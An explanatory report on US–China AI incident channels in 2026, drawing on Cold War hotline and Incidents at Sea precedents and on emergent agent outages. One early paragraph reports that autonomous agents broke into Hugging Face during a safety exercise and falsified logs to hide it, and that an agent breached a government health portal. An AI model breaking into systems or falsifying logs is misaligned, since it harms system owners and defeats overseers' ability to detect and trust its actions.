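# AI incident notification and hotline agreements between major powers

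## What a warning between rival governments is meant to prevent

Under an AI incident notification agreement, one government tells another that an AI system has failed, caused damage or escaped control, so that the other government does not mistake the effects for an attack. The idea comes from the emergency links and accident warnings that the United States and the Soviet Union set up during the Cold War. It is now a practical matter because AI systems act on computer networks across borders, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

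Suppose that card payments begin to fail across one country in the morning. By noon, several hospitals cannot open patient records and are turning ambulances away. Engineers at the banks and hospitals find similar floods of automated requests in their logs. Most of the requests come from servers in a rival country, and many are repeated attempts to log in. The cabinet meets that afternoon to decide whether to cut the network links to the other country, whether to put its own cyber forces on alert, and whether to name a culprit in public, but the engineers want another week to work out what happened.

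The logs are consistent with a state attack, an AI system that escaped from a test in the other country, or ordinary business software stuck in a loop with other business software while nobody on either side was watching. Officials see the effects within hours but may not learn the cause for days or weeks, and they have to act in the meantime. The rival government could also misread its neighbour. It may not know about the failing hospitals, so when it sees the neighbour cut network links and alert its cyber forces, it may reasonably wonder what the neighbour is preparing.

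Parts of this have already happened, though not yet between rivals. VOA recounted in October 2026 how nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator would normally take such concealment as a sign of a human intruder. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considered what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

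The possible consequences of such a misreading are much less certain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one are still lacking. The case for a warning arrangement therefore rests partly on analogy with nuclear accidents and partly on how AI agents behave.

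### How AI agents can cause a failure that nobody planned

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with software tools and limited human direction. While a chatbot can explain how to chase an unpaid invoice, an agent can log into the accounts system, find the invoice, write to the customer and record the payment when it comes. Another agent at the customer's firm may well read and answer the letter, though neither firm has ever tested the two together.

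Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this gap in testing is general, because developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Some of the resulting dangers can arise even if no agent has bad aims. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. Systems that adapt to one another can form feedback loops, and a minor change in how the agents connect can dramatically change the group's behaviour.

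An example with invented numbers shows how such a loop might work. A bank's payment interface can answer 1,000 requests a second, and agents at many firms in several countries send it 900. Each agent follows a sensible rule: if a request gets no answer within a second, the agent sends two more, one to the same address and one by a back-up route that happens to lead to the same machine. A minor fault then cuts the interface's capacity to 800 requests a second for two seconds.

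- In the first second 100 requests go unanswered, so the next second brings the usual 900 plus 200 repeats, or 1,100.
- The interface answers 800 of these and leaves 300, and the following second brings 1,500.
- The fault is over and the capacity is back at 1,000, but 500 requests still go unanswered. The next second brings 1,900, and the one after that 2,700.

The load keeps growing even though nothing is broken any more. If the fault had lasted one second, the load would have stayed at 1,100, and the service would have been slow but would not have collapsed.

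Engineers have known about this problem for decades, and ordinary software usually avoids it by waiting longer before each retry. Agents make it harder to rule out because they improvise. An agent that cannot reach one bank may try another, or look for a different way in, and so spread the overload to systems that had no fault. Many agents may also run on the same underlying model and make the same choice at the same time, a problem that Hammond and colleagues list under homogeneity and correlated failures.

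An emergent agent outage is a failure of digital services that arises from interactions among many agents, without any single faulty system or any intent. Such an outage is awkward for diplomacy because, even if most of the requests come from one country, the reason may be only that firms there run more agents. That country's government has no culprit to hand over and may not know that anything is wrong. Hammond and colleagues raise a related legal question, which is who is liable for harms that no single AI system caused. They also said in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare. A national outage of this kind is still a forecast, though a fairly plausible one.

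### The hotline, the notification duty and rules of conduct

There are three kinds of arrangement for such cases, and press reports tend to call any of them a hotline. A hotline is a standing, direct communication link between two governments, which does not by itself oblige either to use it. A notification duty is a commitment to give the other side specified information about defined events within a set time. Rules of conduct are agreed limits on what forces or systems may do near each other.

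The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American and Soviet leaders had to bargain over Soviet missiles in Cuba largely through ordinary diplomatic channels. Washington took more than 12 hours to process a 3,000-word message from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and by then it had received a second one (Maranzani). *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that President Kennedy and his advisers had contradictory letters and had to guess at Moscow's intentions. The two leaders also struggled to understand each other despite, and perhaps because of, a flurry of direct and indirect messages, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

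Two months after the crisis, the United States put forward a working paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. Its main concern, quoted by Miller, was that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". Moscow accepted the American proposal for a direct link in April 1963. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. It was a teletype connection for written messages, not the red telephone shown in films. *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (Kennedy, 1963) presented it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

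The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is a few sentences long. It requires each government to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The link is for use "in time of emergency", but the memorandum does not define an emergency or require either government to send or answer a message.

Leaders were free to use the Washington–Moscow hotline to reassure or to threaten, and in 1967 they did both. Miller notes that the line stayed unused in the weeks of rising tension before the Arab–Israeli war that June. During the war, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while they worked towards a ceasefire, and some of President Johnson's were plainly attempts to reassure. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by ordering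 the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that a hotline can calm or inflame a crisis, depending on what leaders send through it. A hotline has a further limit in an AI incident, because a leader who can ask the armed forces to explain a military movement may have nothing to report about a flood of requests from private firms' AI agents.

A notification duty sets out when a government must call its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted one in 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, they feared that such a war could start from mechanical failure, human error, an unauthorised act or "a misinterpreted incident". The agreement specified some of the situations in which they would use the hotline and called for notice of activities,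 such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in both capitals. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes the hotline as a channel for heads of government and the centers as the channel for notices required by arms control and other agreements.

A duty to notify leaves less to the judgement of an embarrassed official. Someone who must decide, in the middle of a failure, whether to tell a rival about it will find reasons to wait, but fewer if there is a list of events and a deadline. The duty covers only events that the parties thought to define and that the notifying government has noticed. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, raised the problem of definition in a comment to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, asking whether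 an "incident" is a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A duty also needs a fast line, because a promise to report within the hour does little good if the report goes through an embassy.

Rules of conduct, such as those in the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, are meant to make incidents less likely. Two governments might agree, for example, that neither will run agents against the other's hospital or payment networks, even as a test. Such a rule would make a breach easier to recognise and protest, but it would not help the cabinet find out what had happened on the afternoon of the outage. Nor would it prevent an emergent agent outage, which can occur even when every agent follows the rules.

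### The three messages

The governments in the opening scene may need to send each other any of three messages about an AI incident, depending on what each government knows.

The message "Our system is harming you and we did not intend it" comes from the country where the trouble started. Of the three messages, it is the closest to the Cold War accident notice and probably the most useful if it arrives early, because the sender can explain what it is doing to stop the system and which traffic the other side should block. It is also the hardest to send, because the government must first learn of the failure, most likely from a private company, and then admit it to a competitor that may ask for compensation or for details of the model. A receiving government that already suspects an attack may take the message for a cover story.

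The country that suffers the outage may have reason to send its own message: "we have a failure and do not think you caused it". The rival can often see some of what is happening, such as severed links or cyber units on alert, and will supply its own explanation if it gets none. The American working paper of 1962, as quoted by Miller, raised the same concern about "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation". The drawback is that the sender discloses a weakness before it has been fixed. The wording "do not think" leaves the sender free to correct itself if the investigation later points to the rival.

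The remaining message is the question "Is this yours?" Either government can send it before knowing the cause, without accusing the other or admitting fault. In an emergent agent outage, it may be the only honest message to send, and the honest reply may be "some of it" or "we do not know yet". The Cold War agreements are less helpful here than one might expect. The 1963 memorandum requires prompt delivery of a message but has no provision on replies, and a duty to report one's own accidents does not oblige a government to answer a question about someone else's. To make this message useful, an AI agreement would need to require a reply within a set time, even if the first reply contained no information. Even then, asking the question would reveal something about how well the sender can trace traffic, and a hasty "no" that proved false could do more damage than a slow answer.

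The difference between the messages already matters for the channel that Washington and Beijing are building. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying in November 2026 that the channel would allow each country to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Taken literally, this covers "our system is harming you and we did not intend it", but not the reassurance or the question. It also fits poorly with an outage that no single country's model caused.

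The United States and China have agreed, in nearly identical wording, to establish a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) presents the two versions side by side. As of late November 2026, no public text specifies when either government must use the channel.

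## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The September 2026 channel agreement is one of a few AI commitments that the United States and China have made since 2024. None of them is a treaty. Most exist only in readouts, the summaries that each government writes and publishes after a meeting. Each government decides what to leave out of its readout and can later drop a promise without breaking any law. Negotiators probably agreed on the wording of any sentence that appears in both readouts, while a sentence that appears in only one may only be that government's account of the conversation.

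### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for another round.

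According to both readouts, each side explained its approach to the risks of AI, but the two accounts otherwise have little in common. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had protested American restrictions on its AI industry and that it preferred the United Nations as the main forum. In its readout, the United States also called for open lines of communication on AI risk, but it did not promise to report accidents.

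Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI, but did not specify anything that either side had to do or stop doing.

This modest statement was hard to get, although neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. The United States, Britain and France made a similar declaration in 2022. Before the California summit of 2023, the press expected Biden and Xi to announce a pledge on AI in nuclear command, but they agreed only to hold talks. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the 2022 declaration.

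Much of the difficulty probably came from disputes over nuclear weapons rather than from AI. China has long been wary of discussing nuclear command with a country whose arsenal is several times the size of its own, and it tends to answer requests to do so by asking the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2024 it also suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Even a harmless sentence about nuclear command could look to Beijing like a concession in the talks it had just suspended.

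The Lima wording is also narrower than the Western declaration of 2022. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 declaration also covered human involvement in actions critical to informing that decision and carrying it out. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data and reports incoming missiles with high confidence, another system ranks the possible responses, and a president with only a few minutes to decide approves the top-ranked one. This would still comply with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

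The statement does not limit AI in conventional missile forces, drones or cyber units, or require either country to notify the other of incidents. If a Chinese warning system raised a false alarm and Chinese forces went on alert, Beijing could stay silent without contradicting anything Xi affirmed in Lima. By contrast, the US–Soviet accident agreement of 1971 required immediate notice when a warning system detected unidentified objects and the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

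### From Beijing to New York, 2026

The official AI talks then lapsed from 2024 until May 2026, according to EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence*, an Indian agency story. During President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the two countries agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* for the South China Morning Post.

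AI was a small part of that visit. The heading of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit refers to deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and the text begins with the leaders' agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) explains that this phrase came from Beijing, and Chinese officials apply it to politics and economics as much as to weapons. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. This seems generous, since the public result on AI was a decision to talk.

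The May texts are more useful as a guide to reading the later ones. The White House claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. By September, both governments were publicly calling on Iran to honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story. A claim that only Washington makes is therefore evidence of what it wanted from the meeting, though both governments may later make the claim in softer words.

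On 7 September, China confirmed only that it and the United States remained in communication on AI, as 李 (2026) reported in *中美将举行人工智能对话？中方：双方就AI问题保持沟通*. The AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a meeting about trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua dispatch, devotes one sentence to AI despite its headline, which says only that the teams discussed the subject.

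The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that these talks were the first round of the new AI dialogue. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent chaired them jointly and agreed on a dedicated channel for major AI emergencies. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but tariff negotiators took over the AI talks in 2026. They meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which probably helped them reach an agreement within days. However, the Treasury does not command cyber forces, and a collapse in the trade talks could end the AI talks too.

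Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, offers a more dramatic explanation of the agreement in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). He retells an incident from that spring's US–Iran conflict, which CNN reported on 18 September. According to CNN, an intelligence analyst in a US special operations command used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. The military believed it, aircraft took off, and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up, and the military called off the operation.

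According to Wang, CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the matter. Wang infers that the story led to the channel because CNN published on 18 September, the delegations met on the 20th, and the agreement appeared on the 26th. He acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. His inference looks weak for the dialogue, which the leaders had already decided on in May. It is more plausible for the incident channel, although officials may well have been working on that for months.

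The case is still a good test of what an AI incident channel would have to cover. A Chinese ship was nearly boarded because an American analyst relied on a false answer, even though nothing had escaped from a laboratory and no network had failed. To explain the approaching aircraft, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an error inside its own intelligence service.

### The two September texts

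Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published the results on 26 September, the White House in a fact sheet and the Chinese foreign ministry in a one-page readout. The table below compares the passages on AI. Its sources are a report by the Belarusian state agency BelTA, which translated the American text into Russian, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short English dispatch.

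| | White House fact sheet | Chinese text, as given by Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | No later than November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for incidents concerning SI | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

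The dates differ only slightly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave the American deadline as "by November", which would also have allowed a meeting in October. Under either wording, the next round had to take place before the end of November. Both texts refer to a "next" round, so both governments counted an earlier one, presumably the one in New York.

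The difference over the name could matter more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House claimed the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's dispatch uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and records no agreement on terms. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the old term with the new one, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. According to EdexLive, the order covers official correspondence and other non-statutory documents, and it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to submit wording for a federal definition.

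The United States agreed to a channel for SI incidents before it had a federal definition of SI. The administration uses the word for the whole field, and the two governments most likely mean the same thing. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a narrow legal definition could follow that usage. China would then treat a payment failure caused by ordinary office agents as an AI-related incident, while the United States might not treat it as an SI incident. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could cite this difference. The simplest remedy would be a clause in the operating rules stating that the two terms cover the same systems.

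Neither text gives a date for the channel, though there is a deadline for the next conversation about AI. In the American version, the two countries have *established* the dialogue but have only *agreed to create* the channel. The agreement is a promise to build a hotline, with no duty to report, no threshold for reporting, no time limit and no duty to reply.

The same summit also produced a plan for a memorandum between the two militaries on how to avoid crises and stay in contact during one, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement reported by the Associated Press. A memorandum gives officials a common text to work from, and neither government's September text promised one for the AI channel. The published texts also do not specify which line a government should use when an AI error sets military forces in motion, as it did in the case of the cargo ship. That call could go to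 the Treasury's counterparts in Beijing or to the Chinese military, and in the worst case, each office would assume the other had made it.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful about the summit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". His description fits the intention, but no such institution existed yet for AI.

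### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest public explanation of the channel in New York on 10 November, at an anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping the technology under human control. A direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

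This is the closest the channel has to a stated purpose, and it adds two elements that the September texts lack: the idea of an *alert*, which is a warning rather than a message of any kind, and the word "serious", which implies a threshold. United Daily News likewise wrote of "major" emergencies, but the two September passages refer to AI incidents without specifying their severity.

A speech by one minister does not bind the other country, or even his own. It is also unclear how far the work had advanced. Reuters reported that the two sides "had agreed to establish" the channel. Sputnik, the Russian state agency, carried a Chinese-language report that Washington and Beijing were already setting it up. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), which is based on Phoenix TV's coverage, the Americans hoped to build it together with China. In all three accounts, the channel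 was not yet working on 10 November.

The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng, he urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme, manage their differences and carry out what the two presidents had agreed, including cooperation in science and technology. ifeng's account includes no remark by him on the incident channel or on testing. A dinner speech is an unlikely place to discuss operating rules, so the omission proves little, but Bessent remained the only senior official to have publicly described the channel's purpose.

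A week later, basic questions were still open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu's summary of Wang's commentary, the two sides had also not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and Beijing, insisting on reciprocity, did not want one side to set the threshold alone. China's concern is understandable, because if Washington could decide by itself what counts as serious, it could demand explanations from Beijing while treating its own failures as minor.

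### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He described its scope in at least three different ways.

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the fuller quotation in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers every military decision, down to the routing of a supply truck.
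- SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Smaller actions drop out.
- No major operation should be *launched* without a human being involved. On this version, a commander could approve an operation at the start and leave the individual strikes to machines.

The last reading is plausible. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, raises the same question of whether approval of a whole operation would suffice or a commander must confirm each attack. It also recalls the Lima statement and notes that Bessent was now talking about a wider range of operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The word "involved" is also weak, because it could describe a commander who studies the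 evidence and decides or an operator who presses a button because the screen is green.

No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not present this as an agreement, and it does not mention military decisions.

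Trump did speak of an agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that he announced at a White House press conference on 20 November that the leaders would implement some "joint guardrails". Trump and Xi quite possibly both said something in the meeting that Bessent then summarised in his own words. Xi's line about human control is compatible with Bessent's version, and China had accepted the narrower principle on nuclear weapons in 2024. But China has published no statement of what it promised.

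The Lima statement is still the firmer of the two commitments, although it covers much less, because both governments published the same point about a specific decision. In Shenzhen, an American minister described a broad principle, and China published a broader and vaguer one.

Even a precise version of the Shenzhen principle would not replace a duty to warn. In the cargo ship case, an analyst asked the question, officers accepted the answer, and crews flew the aircraft, so a rule requiring human involvement was satisfied from the start. One person prevented a clash by reading the report more carefully than the others. If that person had been on leave, the boarding party could have followed the principle and still caused a crisis.

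### What each government wants and what it holds back

The United States wants to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding without slowing its own companies. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. In Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. These remarks suggest that he will accept joint safety measures as long as they do not put American firms at a competitive disadvantage. An incident channel meets that condition more easily than most proposals because it does not limit what anyone may build.

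Some former US officials also argued, in Chow's report, that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress to support talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible, because an honest incident notice would reveal a vulnerability that the Americans might use for other purposes.

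Bessent has his own reservations. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, he said on 10 November. On CNBC ten days later he called Chinese models dangerous and claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That claim is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 by agents built with OpenAI models. It is also an unfortunate view for the leader of the American side of the dialogue to hold, because a channel for accidents depends on officials accepting that harmful traffic from the other country may be unintended. If he already blames China, he may take a Chinese notice that a system has escaped control as an admission of guilt.

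Both militaries also have reasons to give software a larger role. Defense chief Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thought this made clear limits necessary, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither plan contradicts the Shenzhen principle, but the pursuit of speed makes careful human review harder, and the principle will do little to prevent this because it doesn't define its terms.

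China's clearest stated aim, in Xi's words and in the Lima statement, is human control. Beijing also wants wider international rules for military AI. In late November China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to a report on the Egyptian site El Balad. China took a similar position in Geneva in 2024. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" leaves little room for such rules, so the bilateral channel may be the part of China's programme that Washington can accept.

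China's main grievance is US controls on advanced chips. Greer had kept chip exports off the agenda in September, according to Huxiu, which probably made the agreement easier to reach. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. On 4 December, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

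It is mildly encouraging that the leaders met as planned after the November restrictions. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over a dispute about Taiwan, but it did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the new chip rules. The two governments may also have more common ground than their rhetoric suggests. Gulf News reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. A government that considers such tools too dangerous to export has an interest in learning quickly when one escapes.

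### The November round and the Miami summit

Public accounts differ on when the second round of the dialogue was due. Huxiu had expected it in Shenzhen, and Bessent told his New York audience that the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. United Daily News reported that both sides had formally confirmed a round for 27 November. It said the teams had been settling the agenda, participants and topics in person and online, as part of the trade consultations. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a note that the next dialogue was due that month, which suggests that the editors did not count Shenzhen as the second round. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

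As of 4 December, no English- or Chinese-language news report had confirmed that the 27 November round took place or described anything it settled. The round may have happened with little coverage, since Xinhua gave the AI part of the New York round only one sentence. It may also have been delayed, in which case the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves on AI. Either way, no rules for the channel had been published.

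The next occasion for an announcement is the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Trump expects China to be represented there, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026), and Reuters expected him and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Any discussion of the incident channel will have to share their time with two matters left unfinished in Shenzhen, the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the tariff truce.

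## Adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement to AI

Officials writing operating rules for the AI incident channel can start from an agreement that specialists on military AI have already pointed to, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of conduct for warships and military aircraft that met on the high seas, and on a routine for the two navies to review what had gone wrong. Much of the agreement could carry over to drones and crewless ships with modest changes. Most of the rules of conduct do not work for software agents, but the review routine is worth keeping.

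### What the two navies agreed

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea. Ships steered at each other or shouldered each other aside, aircraft flew low over ships, and crews pointed weapons at vessels they had no intention of sinking. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS Essex on 25 May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer that was trying to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. Neither government wanted this harassment to start a war, but an officer who sees a missile launcher turn towards his ship may have only seconds to judge whether an attack is coming.

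Washington proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. The negotiators then needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to the practical nature of the talks, which naval staffs conducted away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the bomber crashed.

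Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists summarise the main terms:

- Ships keep well clear of each other and do not hinder ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship on surveillance stays far enough away not to embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks on the other side. Ships do not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, and aircraft do not perform aerobatics over ships.
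- Ships in sight of each other use agreed signals when they manoeuvre, and warn the other side when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies pass information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent them in the two capitals.
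- The two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

The Soviet delegation also asked for a fixed stand-off distance, which the Americans rejected. The agreement kept to general rules of conduct, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. A fixed distance would have been easier to check than "well clear", which depends on the judgement of captains who broadly agree on what is dangerous, as captains in the two navies did in 1972.

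The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, gives the clearest account of the routine for handling incidents. A crew reports a possible violation promptly, without waiting to collect evidence, so that the navy can discuss it with the Russian attaché shortly afterwards. A detailed account follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart reconstructing the ships' movements and, ideally, video, which the instruction calls "by far the most convincing evidence". Commanders must document alleged American violations as well as Russian ones. The instruction states that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", so an officer can ask what happened without making an accusation.

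A ship sends its signals by flag, flashing light or radio. It first sends the group YV1, which means that a special US–Russian code follows, and then the code for its message. This lets a captain announce a manoeuvre without speaking the other captain's language.

The agreement has two limits that matter for AI. First, it binds only armed forces and their support ships. A 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on non-military ships, which protects merchant crews but requires no specific action from them. Second, the agreement covers submarines only while they are on the surface, presumably because a submerged one cannot exchange signals or be seen to keep its distance.

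### How far the agreement reduced incidents

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. He takes these figures from Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and such round numbers are probably estimates. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than before the agreement, but he gave no count.

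Even if the 60 per cent fall is accurate, the agreement probably did not cause all of it. Nixon and Brezhnev were already improving relations in 1972, and both had other reasons to restrain their crews. The navies also negotiated after a run of dangerous years, and such runs often ease on their own. On the other hand, the new reporting routine gave crews a reason to record incidents they had previously ignored, which would tend to raise the count and make a fall more impressive.

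During the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred between them, thanks in part to the agreement. The absence of serious incidents during the war is better evidence than the annual count, because good relations can hardly explain it.

In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States alleged that the Soviets had violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). If the American account is right, Soviet crews knew the rules and ignored them.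 American naval officials still took their complaint to the Soviet naval attaché, so the process for handling incidents kept working even though the rules had failed to prevent them.

The agreement most likely reduced accidents between crews who wanted to avoid them, but did much less to prevent deliberate pressure. Governments evidently found such agreements useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve with Moscow, the latest of which, with Turkey, took effect in 2008. According to the U.S. Navy, American and Russian officers were still holding their yearly review in July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea.

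### The proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worked out a version of the agreement for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They were mainly concerned with military drones or crewless ships meeting a rival's forces in a disputed area. A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when that no longer makes sense. If the system has lost its communication link, nobody can call it back. The rival also cannot tell whether a shot from such a system is a signal from the other government or a fault.

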